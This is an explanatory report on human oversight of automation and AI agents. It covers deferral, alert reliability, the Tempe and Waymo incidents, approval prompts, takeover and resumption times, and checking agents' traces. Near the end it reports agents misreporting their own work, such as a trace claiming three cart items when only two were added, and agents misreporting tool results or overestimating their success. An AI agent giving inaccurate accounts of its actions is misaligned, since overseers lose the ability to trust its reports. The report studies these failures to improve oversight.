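Developers choose the threshold τ so that the model decides a set share of cases, called the coverage. At 90 percent coverage, people decide the other 10 percent. The score can be the model's largest class probability, or it can compare the model's confidence with an estimate of how likely the person is to be right. In more advanced versions, developers train the model and the deferral rule together. The aim is to use people's time where it improves the result most.

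*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that this selection changes the mix of cases people see. Models tend to be less confident about classes that were rare in their training data, so they defer a larger share of those cases. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3 percent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. At 90 percent coverage, where the model defers about 10 percent of all scans, three methods deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the scans with a collapsed lung. If 300 of 10,000 patients had a collapsed lung and the model deferred 48 percent of them, the radiologist would see 144 such cases among 1,000 deferred scans, or 14 percent, compared with 3 percent of all patients.

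Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix of images affects people's judgment. They had 226 participants each sort 150 galaxy images, all deferred by a model, into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some participants saw equal numbers of both, and the others saw either 90% smooth or 90% non-smooth images. Participants were not told whether their answers were correct.

People did worse on whichever class was more common. They classified 79 percent of the smooth galaxies correctly when one in ten galaxies was smooth, 72 percent when the classes were equally common, and 62 percent when nine in ten were smooth. This is the reverse of the prevalence effect, in which people miss the rare class.

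Signal detection theory helps explain the result. When most galaxies were smooth, participants correctly classified 62 percent of the smooth ones and 86 percent of the others. They therefore answered "smooth" only about 57 percent of the time, although 90 percent of the galaxies were smooth. Their sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well they could tell the two kinds apart, works out at about 1.4, practically the same as with an equal mix. But they had become more reluctant to say "smooth".

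Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and adjusted their answers to fit it. Consistent with this, an exploratory analysis found that participants who saw an uneven mix were more often wrong when they changed their answer after a long run of identical ones. Participants had seen six examples of each class beforehand, which may have encouraged them to expect equal numbers. Experts who know their field, or who learn how their cases turned out, might not make this mistake.

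The finding undermines the assumption, common in the design of these systems, that people's accuracy does not depend on which cases the model sends them. If a hospital measures its radiologists' accuracy on ordinary scans and uses the result to decide which scans the model should defer to them, the estimate may be wrong for the deferred scans. The hospital should measure their accuracy on the mix of scans they will receive.

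Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test this. The warning could overcorrect, because people who know that nine in ten cases belong to one class have good reason to favor that answer and may then miss more of the rest. Adding routine cases would even out the mix, but balancing 90 smooth and 10 non-smooth galaxies takes 80 more non-smooth ones, which nearly doubles the work. It would take less work to tell reviewers the expected mix and how serious each kind of mistake is, then check their accuracy on each class separately.

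## Alerting the operator

A system that detects a dangerous or unfamiliar case still has to get a person to act on it. The designer of an alert must decide when to interrupt, how early, through which senses, how much certainty to convey, and what to ask. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car sounded its alert a fifth of a second before it fatally struck a pedestrian. In Austin in 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and requested help in time, but received a wrong answer.

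### Ignored alerts and unchecked silence

False alarms and misses affect people differently. Suppose a tool puts a red warning on database commands that it classifies as dangerous. If most of the warnings are needless, the developer stops taking them seriously. If the tool leaves some dangerous commands unmarked, the developer can no longer trust the unmarked ones and has to read every command. The researcher Joachim Meyer called acting when an alert appears "compliance" and refraining from action when there is no alert "reliance".

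Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, reviews experiments comparing false alarms with misses. In one, by Dixon and Wickens (2006), people flew a simulated mission while an alert helped them watch for system failures. The alert caught ten failures for each of two groups, but it also gave one group five false alarms and missed five failures for the other, so it was right 67 percent of the time for both. The false alarms made people worse at monitoring for failures, while the misses made them worse at their other tasks, presumably because they spent more time watching the gauges themselves.

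The two effects overlap. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, with alerts that were right 60 percent of the time, misses affected only reliance, while false alarms affected both reliance and compliance. People who got false alarms also did worse on a separate tracking task than people who had no alerts. A false alarm is an obvious error, which may be why it also makes people trust the system less when it gives no alert.

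False alarms are sometimes preferable to misses, however. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots an alert for nearby aircraft. The alert was right 75 percent of the time, and the pilots did better when it produced four false alarms for every miss than when it produced equal numbers of both. A pilot can dismiss a false traffic alert with a look at the display. False alarms are much more disruptive when the operator has to stop work for ten minutes to investigate.

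Schuler also pooled results from many experiments. As the share of correct alerts rose, people followed more of them without checking, with a slope of 0.74. If 90 percent of alerts are correct instead of 80 percent, people will follow about 7 more in every 100 without checking. People also relied on silence without checking more often as the share of correct silences rose, with a slope of 0.89. This is mostly sensible, but people will check very little when silence is nearly always correct. Alerts therefore need a backup for the events they miss, such as a limit on what the AI system may do.

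### How reliable an alert must be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) collected 35 results that compared people's performance with and without an imperfect aid. Aids that were right more than about 70 percent of the time tended to help, while people tended to do worse with less reliable aids than with no aid. Reliability explained 41 percent of the variation in the results, so other factors mattered at least as much.

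Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis with stricter methods for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show on air traffic controllers' radar displays. From 12 studies they estimated a threshold of 65 percent, but the true value could plausibly be from 39 to 72 percent, so an alert that is right half the time could help or harm. They found no reliable link between an aid's benefit and its hit rate, its false-alarm rate or the share of its alerts that were right, though 12 studies may be too few to detect one.

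A threshold for the share of correct judgments is also hard to apply when dangerous events are rare. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 commands, catches 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and raises 12 false alarms. It is right 98.6 percent of the time, because the 978 harmless commands it didn't flag count as successes. Excluding those commands, it is right in 8 of 22 cases, or 36 percent. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the aviation tool, which scored above their whole range when they counted many uneventful aircraft pairs as successes and below it when they counted none.

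Poor alerts can do harm because people do not always ignore them. According to Wickens and Colcombe, people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75 percent of the time, even when they would do better without it. The safest course is to compare operators' performance on the actual task with and without the alert.

An alert's effect also depends on whether the operator can check it. Schuler describes four experiments in which Manzey and colleagues (2014) used a simulated chemical plant and varied the share of correct alarms from 10 to 90 percent. When participants had no way to check an alarm, some ignored at least 90 percent of them, but only when half or fewer of the alarms were correct. When participants could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer alarms, even if checking took more effort. They went back to ignoring alarms when their other work became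 more demanding. A designer who cannot make an alert more accurate can still make it more useful by making it quick to check.

### Showing how certain the system is

A graded alert indicates how likely the problem is to be real, for example by labeling it "possible" or "likely". Suppose a tool raises 100 alerts, of which 10 are right. If it labels 12 of them "likely", and 7 of those are right, the operator can deal with those 12 at once. Only 3 of the other 88 are right, so those 88 can wait for a scheduled review if the delay does no harm.

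The experimental evidence for graded alerts is mixed. Sorkin and colleagues (1988) compared alerts with two and four levels while people tracked a target with a joystick. Four levels improved performance only when the tracking was difficult. The study had just six participants, although they completed about 8,000 trials. In a 2017 radar simulation by Fletcher and colleagues, a graded alert changed how readily people reported enemy submarines and where they directed their attention, but it did not make them better at recognizing the submarines.

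Operators may do better if they also know how often alerts of each kind are right. Wang and colleagues (2009) gave people an aid that identified soldiers as friendly or unknown. People relied on the aid more appropriately if they knew how often a soldier it labelled "unknown" was an enemy. In contrast, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) gave people the aid's hit rate and found no improvement in performance. An operator needs to know how many such alerts are real, and the hit rate alone does not show that.

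Counts are easier to use than probabilities. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems and asked how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. The physicians reached the right answer in 10 percent of cases when they received probabilities and in 46 percent when they received the same information as counts. An alert could therefore read "7 of the last 12 warnings like this were real". The count has to come from cases that somebody has checked, because AI agents' own estimates of their success are often far too high.

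### The Tempe crash

In the Tempe crash, the alert came much too late. On the night of March 18, 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, as an Uber test car approached at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's system and the operator did.

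| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looked down toward the center console, where her cell phone was |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Laser sensors switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; the system predicted no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
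| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency, but held back braking for one second and gave no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Began steering, at 39 mph |

The operator got no alert until 5.4 seconds after the system first detected the pedestrian. For 4.4 of those seconds, the system did not recognize the danger. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified the object, it discarded the record of the object's earlier movement. It therefore kept treating a person walking into the car's path as a new object that was standing still or traveling along the next lane.

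The last second of the delay was deliberate. Uber told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The pause gave the system time to verify the hazard, or the operator time to take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the pause began, even though Uber's design relied on her as the main protection in an emergency. A system can alert the operator on weaker evidence than it needs to brake, because a needless beep is much less dangerous than needless hard braking.

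Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have been too late. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted the operator that it was switching off, and she had taken three seconds to assume control. An alert 3.9 seconds before impact would have come when the car was 243 feet from the point of collision. At the average braking police judged possible on that road, she could have stopped in time if she had started braking within about 2.6 seconds. If she had taken three seconds again, she would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 27 mph instead of 39.

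At that point, however, the system had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle in the next lane. An alert for every vehicle in the next lane would sound constantly, and operators would soon ignore it. The repeated changes of classification were a more specific sign of trouble. The car could have responded by slowing slightly, giving the system and the operator more time without interrupting anyone.

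The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator, it concluded, would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and failing to guard against automation complacency. Uber had turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving. After the crash, Uber made these features available again, changed its system to keep an object's movement history, and allowed the system to brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision.

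The designer of any supervised system can measure the delay between the first sign of trouble in the system's records and the first sign that reaches the operator. The designer should have a reason for each part of that delay, and the time left afterward has to be enough for a slow operator to respond.

### Sound, vibration and light

An alert also has to reach an operator who is looking elsewhere. Someone looking down at a phone can hear a sound but may miss a warning light. Zhang and colleagues' (2019) meta-analysis of 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation found that drivers responded sooner when the request came by sound or vibration than when it was only visual or there was no request. In the studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots also missed fewer inappropriate instructions when they heard them as well as read them.

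Combining sound and vibration can help a little more. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues, drivers touched the steering wheel sooner with both than with vibration alone. They did not brake or change lanes detectably sooner, so the combination seems to have attracted their attention faster without helping them decide faster. Some signals came from the left or right side of the seat to indicate a direction, but most drivers never realized this. Designers should not expect people to work out what a signal means if nobody has explained it to them.

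An alert sound may go unnoticed in a noisy room, vibration requires contact with a seat, phone or watch, and text takes time to read. Two tasks that use the same sense can also interfere with each other, so a spoken alert suits a developer who is reading code better than one who is on a call. A sensible alert starts with a short sound or vibration to get attention, followed by text that stays on the screen until the operator responds. Designers should reserve this combination for cases that need a prompt response, because operators will learn to ignore a sound that accompanies every routine message.

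### The school bus question

The Waymo car in Austin sent its question at the right time, while it was stopped in clear daylight. The NTSB reports that a remote agent answered "No" to "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Another car followed, and six vehicles passed the bus in all.

NTSB's preliminary report does not describe what was on the agent's screen. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) says agents can generally watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D picture of what the car detects around it. With those tools working properly, an agent could probably have seen the lights and the stop arms. But an agent who looked only briefly might have looked between flashes of the strobing lights, and other traffic might have hidden the stop arms for a moment. Until NTSB publishes more, nobody outside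 the investigation can tell whether the agent had a poor view, misread a good one or pressed the wrong button.

Whatever the cause, the question had weaknesses. It asked two things at once, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. It also left out that the car had already stopped and might drive on after a "No". The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* quotes Waymo as saying that its cars often send multiple-choice questions. A better question would have been "Are the bus's red lights flashing or its stop arms out?", with the answers "Yes, keep waiting", "Can't tell, keep waiting" and "No, drive past the bus".

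A wrong "No" could have led the car to hit a child, while a wrong "Yes" would only have delayed an empty car. The car could therefore have accepted a "Yes" immediately but required further evidence, such as a clear camera view of retracted stop arms, before acting on a "No". Asking a second agent would help less than it seems, because two people looking at the same unclear picture are likely to make the same mistake.

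Waymo's working practices may also affect agents' answers. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that it measures agents on correctness and handling time. Agents therefore have some reason to answer quickly, although Waymo immediately removes their certification when they make a mistake. The cars may ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve most requests before an agent answers. This provides extra checks, but agents might come to assume that their answers rarely matter. Waymo could counter this by marking the few questions whose answers the car will act on, and by not timing those answers.

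The January incident had a different cause from Waymo's earlier school bus violations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, traces the earlier violations to an August 2025 software release. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on because the software determined that they were in its way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and finished updating its cars on November 17. However, Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator is now reviewing happened after November 2025. It is unclear how many involved a remote agent. The safety of a request for help depends on the answer and what the system does with it, so a company should investigate wrong answers as thoroughly as software faults.

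### Better approval prompts

An AI agent's approval prompt is also an alert, but the action awaiting approval is almost always harmless. Users approve more than nine in ten of Claude Code's permission prompts, so a developer can hardly treat each one as a warning. The first remedy is to prompt only for actions that are consequential or hard to reverse, such as deleting live data, sending messages, making payments, publishing, or changing who has access. Reading a file or editing a copy that the developer can restore does not need a prompt.

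Suppose an agent takes 60 actions to complete a task. It reads 45 files, makes 12 edits that are easy to undo, sends two emails to a customer and deletes one database table. If the software prompts the developer about every action and each prompt takes ten seconds, the review takes ten minutes. If it prompts the developer only twice, once about both emails and once about the deletion, the developer can spend a minute on each prompt and still save eight minutes.

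Grouping works when the actions belong to one decision. The two emails concern the same customer, so it makes sense to read them together. Putting the deletion in the same group would hide the most dangerous step among routine ones. The prompt should also list every item in a group and let the developer reject one without rejecting the rest. If an agent wants to send invoices to 12 customers, a list of names and amounts may reveal a wrong address that "Send 12 emails?" would hide.

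When software shows fewer prompts, developers rely more on the absence of a prompt as a sign that everything is fine. They will tend to assume this even when the software has misclassified a dangerous command as routine. The software should therefore keep a short, readable list of what it allowed without asking, and someone should check a sample of it. Permissions still need to block the worst actions, because reviewers may not read the list in time.

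A prompt is most useful while the answer can still change the plan. If an agent's plan includes moving customer records to a new format, the agent should ask before it spends an hour rewriting other code to match. It should ask again just before an irreversible step if the facts have changed since the developer approved the plan. For example, approval to delete 200 records should not cover a command that would affect 40,000. If nobody answers, the agent can continue with work that does not depend on the decision, but it should not treat silence as approval.

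The prompt should contain the evidence the developer needs, since people in the chemical plant experiments ignored fewer alarms when they could check them. Many developers will not open another window to find out which database a command will reach, especially when they are busy. Wherever possible, the evidence should come from the system that the command will affect, because an agent that has mistaken the live database for the test database will probably repeat the mistake in its description of the command.

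### A bad alert rewritten

A developer has asked an agent to clear out test data, and the agent is about to run the command on the live database. A typical bad prompt would be:

> The agent wants to run a database command. Allow?
>
> Yes / No / Always allow

Nothing in this prompt distinguishes the command from the hundred harmless ones before it. The developer could find the mistake only by reading the command and knowing which database the agent was connected to. "Always allow" would also remove the chance to catch the next mistake. A better version would be:

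> **Delete 40,000 customer records from the LIVE database?**
>
> You asked the agent to clear test data. The test database contains 200 records.
>
> The last backup is 14 hours old. You would lose any changes made since then.
>
> Keep the records / Show me the records / Delete 40,000 live records

The software gets both record counts directly from the databases before it shows the prompt. It plays a short sound because the agent cannot continue with this step until the developer answers. Each button names its result, so a developer who clicks without reading the rest may still notice the word "live". If the software cannot count the records, the prompt should show "number of records unknown", and the delete button should stay disabled until someone has counted them.

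## Rebuilding understanding of what the system has done

A good alert can get an operator to act within seconds, but understanding what the system did while they weren't following it takes longer. A driver can have both hands on the wheel before knowing how fast the car behind is approaching, and a developer can answer an approval prompt before remembering what the agent was supposed to be doing. Response times therefore overstate how ready people are.

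### How quickly drivers take over

Takeover time is the time from a request to intervene, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

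Much of that range reflects how much time the drivers had. In the slowest study, drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, gives average takeover times for the most common time budgets. The last column shows the budget minus the takeover time.

| Time available | Average takeover time | Time left after takeover |
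|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

Drivers who have more time use some of it to check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking over, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. In several of the studies, drivers who had little time or were under heavy mental load responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering hard. Karimi (2025) likewise says that a short time budget makes drivers take over sooner but less well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should concentrate on giving drivers enough time, and not necessarily aim for a low average takeover time.

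Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average, and having closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, though that estimate comes from only a few studies. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over, so experiments in which people take over repeatedly probably underestimate how long a driver who has not had to intervene for months would need.

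The averages also leave out the most dangerous cases. Some drivers did not respond before the simulated crash, so they had no takeover time to include. Almost all the studies used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

Later reviews have not produced a single reliable figure either. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and still found large differences in takeover time. In *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a review of 51 studies, takeover times were 64.7 percent shorter with takeover alerts and 14.8 percent shorter with head-up displays. Heavier traffic was also associated with faster takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had to consider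 other vehicles took longer. Both findings could be right, because traffic gives drivers more to check but can also make the situation more urgent. In *Non driving related tasks and drivers takeover time* (2024), another meta-analysis, most of the factors that might have explained the differences had no significant effect.

On real roads, it can be hard to say when a takeover begins. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers often intervene without any request, so it measures when each driver first acted relative to the moment the automation disengaged. It also cites an experiment in which drivers under no time pressure took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over. Planning around the average from such an experiment would leave the slowest drivers far too little time.

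### How long steering and awareness take to recover

Takeover time ends with the driver's first action, which may be a poor one. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* argues that reaction time alone is not enough to judge the quality of a takeover, and examines how long drivers take to stabilize the car. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to do this.

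Awareness of the traffic also builds up gradually. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each scene, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and indicated how fast each was moving relative to their own. Their placement of the cars improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. In terms of situation awareness, people perceived where the cars were well before they had the information to project where they would be next.

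Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) tested whether drivers looked for hazards that were not yet visible, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked truck. Drivers taking back control from automation needed about 8 seconds before they anticipated these hazards as well as people who had been driving manually all along.

| What the driver regains | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| A first action on the controls | 2.7 seconds on average |
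| Knowledge of where the other cars are | 7 to 12 seconds |
| Anticipation of hidden hazards | 8 seconds |
| Knowledge of how fast the other cars are moving | 20 seconds or more |
| Steady steering | 35 to 40 seconds |

These times come from different experiments, so a planner should not add them together or treat them as exact. Lu and colleagues' participants watched the screen from the start and had no phone to put down, so a distracted driver might need longer. The gap between acting and understanding is still large enough to matter, because at 72 mph a car travels about 640 meters in the 20 seconds a driver may need to judge the speeds of the surrounding traffic.

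Planners need to budget time separately for taking control and for understanding the situation, because a fast takeover doesn't show that the driver understands what is happening. If possible, the automation should keep driving until the driver has looked around, then hand over control. A remote agent also needs to understand the scene. Video of the seconds before the car stopped would show which vehicles were moving, which a single image cannot do.

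### Why resuming a task is slow

Operators who return to an earlier task also have to recover their own train of thought. The resumption lag is the time a person needs after an interruption before the first useful action on the old task. The psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton explained it in 2002 with a theory called memory for goals. According to the theory, people keep several goals in memory, and the most active one directs what they do. A goal becomes more active each time a person uses it and less active as time passes. In a simple form,

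activation = ln(n / √T),

where n is how many times the person has called the goal to mind and T is the time since they first formed it.

Suppose a developer spends ten minutes setting up a coding agent and thinks of the agent's goal 20 times. With T in seconds, the goal's activation is ln(20 / √600), or −0.20. The developer then works on something else for two hours and thinks of that new goal 60 times. By the end, the agent's goal has fallen to −1.49, while the new goal is at −0.35. Only the relative values matter. When the developer returns to the agent, the new goal is still more active and interferes with recall of the agent's goal.

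The theory also explains why reminders help, since a cue associated with a goal adds to its activation. A chat window that shows only the agent's last 20 commands is a poor cue because those commands may relate to a minor step. The original request is a better cue, if the developer can see it without scrolling through two hours of text. Altmann and Trafton developed the theory mainly for much shorter interruptions, so the numbers in the example illustrate the direction of the effect but do not predict how long a developer will need.

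Recovery continues even after the first useful action. Altmann and Trafton (2007) measured people's responses after more than 13,000 interruptions of a complex task. Response times kept falling over about the first ten responses, a period of about 15 seconds. Altmann and Trafton suggest that people recover the context piece by piece, with each remembered piece helping them recall the next.

Even a short interruption can make people lose their place in a task. In a 2014 experiment by Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, people had to carry out a series of steps in a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they lost their place, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. An operator who has only glanced at a message may therefore repeat or skip a check without realizing it. A visible checklist that records which steps are complete protects against this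 better than a reminder to concentrate.

Preparing for an interruption also helps. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) found that people resumed a task faster if they had eight seconds' warning, which gave them time to think about what they would do next. Before leaving an agent running, a developer can write down the goal and the first thing to check on returning. The note takes less than a minute to write and provides a cue that does not depend on memory.

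However, operators can remember only what they once knew. Unlike a half-written letter, an AI agent's work may change while the operator is away. An operator may return to find 14 changed files, and because they never saw those changes being made, the system has to describe them.

### Replays and lists of changes

St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) compared a fast replay with a list that explicitly named what had changed. Participants monitored aircraft on a display and had to find the important changes after an interruption. The list helped them more, although a replay seems like the natural solution.

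A replay has some of the same problems as live monitoring. The viewer has to notice each change as it happens and remember it until the end, and may miss changes when several things move at once (change blindness). Even at 20 times normal speed, two hours of an agent's work would take six minutes to watch, and few people could read anything at that speed. A list of changes stays on the screen, and the operator can sort it to read the most important ones first.

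The designer has to decide what belongs in the list and may leave out events they don't expect, such as an agent changing access permissions. The list also removes the order and context that show how one event led to another. An operator who knows that a car stopped, waited and then drove on may still need the video to understand why. It makes sense to start with the list and replay only the events that need explaining.

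Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) developed recovery aids that let people supervising several simulated drones review earlier events instead of reconstructing them from the current map. In a later experiment, Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014) gave the supervisor of a simulated drone team an interactive timeline of past events on a separate display. People with the timeline recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately. Choosing which event to inspect probably helps, because operators don't have to go through everything else.

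In *Situation Awareness Recovery* (2014), Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues studied recovery as a process in its own right, tracking people's eye movements after interruptions. Part of the process is scanning the scene again before acting. A display can make this easier by keeping items in the same place. If a dashboard sorts 12 agents by their latest activity, the operator has to find each one again after every absence. Fixed positions, with a mark beside whatever has changed, would let the operator use their memory of the layout.

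These experiments used maps and vehicles, and the absences were much shorter than a lunch break. Changes made by AI agents are also harder to list than the movement of an aircraft, since one edited line can change how a whole program behaves. An explicit list should still help, because people don't have to spot and remember the changes themselves. How well they understand the listed changes is a separate question.

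### Displays of actions, reasons and expectations

A list of changes covers the past, but an operator also needs to know what the system is doing now and what will happen next. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model for displays that show this, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. Its three levels correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The examples describe a coding agent moving a shop's product catalog to a new database.

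| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goal, current state and actions | "Copying products: 6,000 of 9,000 complete" |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it is working under | "Copying in small batches because the shop is open" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Finished in about 20 minutes; about 50 products may fail because they have no price" |

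The third level is the most useful for deciding whether to intervene. A developer who learns that 50 products may fail can add the missing prices before those products disappear from the shop. The third level also lets the operator test the system's understanding. If the copy takes an hour or 900 products fail, the agent was wrong about something, and the developer has a reason to look more closely.

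Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model with 30 people who chose between plans for a team of unmanned vehicles, with advice from a software agent. When the display included more of the three levels, participants were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and they did not take longer or have a higher workload. In a review of 17 studies from safety-critical fields, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) also found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, generally without added workload.

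Null results are common outside this group of studies. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) note that explanations of AI behavior have often failed to improve people's understanding, their decisions or their ability to tell when to rely on the AI. They also cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that a person and an AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone.

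Detecting a failure is harder than understanding a system that works. A display can help if it shows that the system's reasons conflict with something the operator knows. It can do harm if it repeats the system's mistake, as happened in the air traffic control experiment when the highlighting failed along with the automation. A planner should therefore find out whether each part of a display comes from the system's own account or from an independent measurement. For example, "6,000 products copied" is more trustworthy if it is a count from the new database than if it is the agent's own report.

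### Checking what a computer-use agent did

The most direct evidence about people returning to an AI agent's work comes from three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 participants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser by clicking and typing. Their system, Magentic-UI, shows a trace of its work that includes the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

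In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan or take over the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and they still did not get the right answer. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. One noticed because they happened to look at the right moment, and the other because the agent prompted them.

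Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many wanted to do other work while the agent ran, but one said that it was hard to go back after missing a point. Others saw a warning sign and carried on, including one who noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter views of the same work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked each statement to a screenshot, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked summary and 65 percent with the specification. They took almost nine minutes per task with the specification and about six and a half with each of the others.

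Each view came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may be because the questions differed in difficulty. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained in writing that the agent had followed a reasonable process. But a reasonable process can still go wrong in one step, such as reading the price for the wrong day. A flowchart shows that the agent "checked the price" but not whether it read the right one.

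The third study tested a full redesign built around the specification. The redesign marked each requirement with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original trace for four and the redesign for the other four. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

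| | Original trace | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

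When participants caught a wrong answer, they did so 41 seconds faster with the redesign. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report this as a Hedges' g of −0.65, which is the difference between the two averages divided by their standard deviation (about 62 seconds), with a small correction for sample size. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1.54 to 0.12, so a time saving is likely but not certain. Over all tasks, including those where people missed the error, the redesign saved only about 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

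The gain in accuracy was small (g = 0.18) and came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers. They caught no more errors, accepting 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

People who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right with the redesigned trace than with the original (g = 0.85, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 1.88). With the original, participants were noticeably less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the correct ones, but this difference disappeared with the redesign. Rechecking any answer that felt uncertain would therefore have worked better with the original trace, even though people found it more cumbersome.

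The check marks may be the cause. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own trace, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, that requirement still got a green mark. One participant pointed out that the marks looked 100 percent confident. A better display would use green marks only for requirements that a separate check had confirmed, and neutral marks for those the agent only reported meeting.

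The third study had only 12 participants, too few to detect a modest improvement in accuracy. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task, which may have made accuracy similar with both interfaces. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday use. An operator with less time or motivation could do worse with both interfaces.

The list of assumptions and the report of what the agent looked for but failed to find still seem worth keeping. Participants in the second and third studies valued the list, and some used it to find errors. They also wanted to know about failed searches. The aquarium visitors would have known exactly what to check if the agent had reported, "I could not find the child's price, so I estimated it."

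### The agent's account and the record of its actions

One participant in the first study ordered a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had put all three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two. A better-written trace would have contained the same mistake, but the participant could have caught it in seconds by looking at the cart.

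A language model writes an agent's summary of its work, so the summary can be wrong for the same reasons as the work. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that invent tools, use real tools with the wrong settings or misreport what a tool returned. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A plan shows only the intended steps. To find out what the agent did, a developer needs records from the systems it acted on, such as the code's version history, the database's log or the mail server's list of sent messages.

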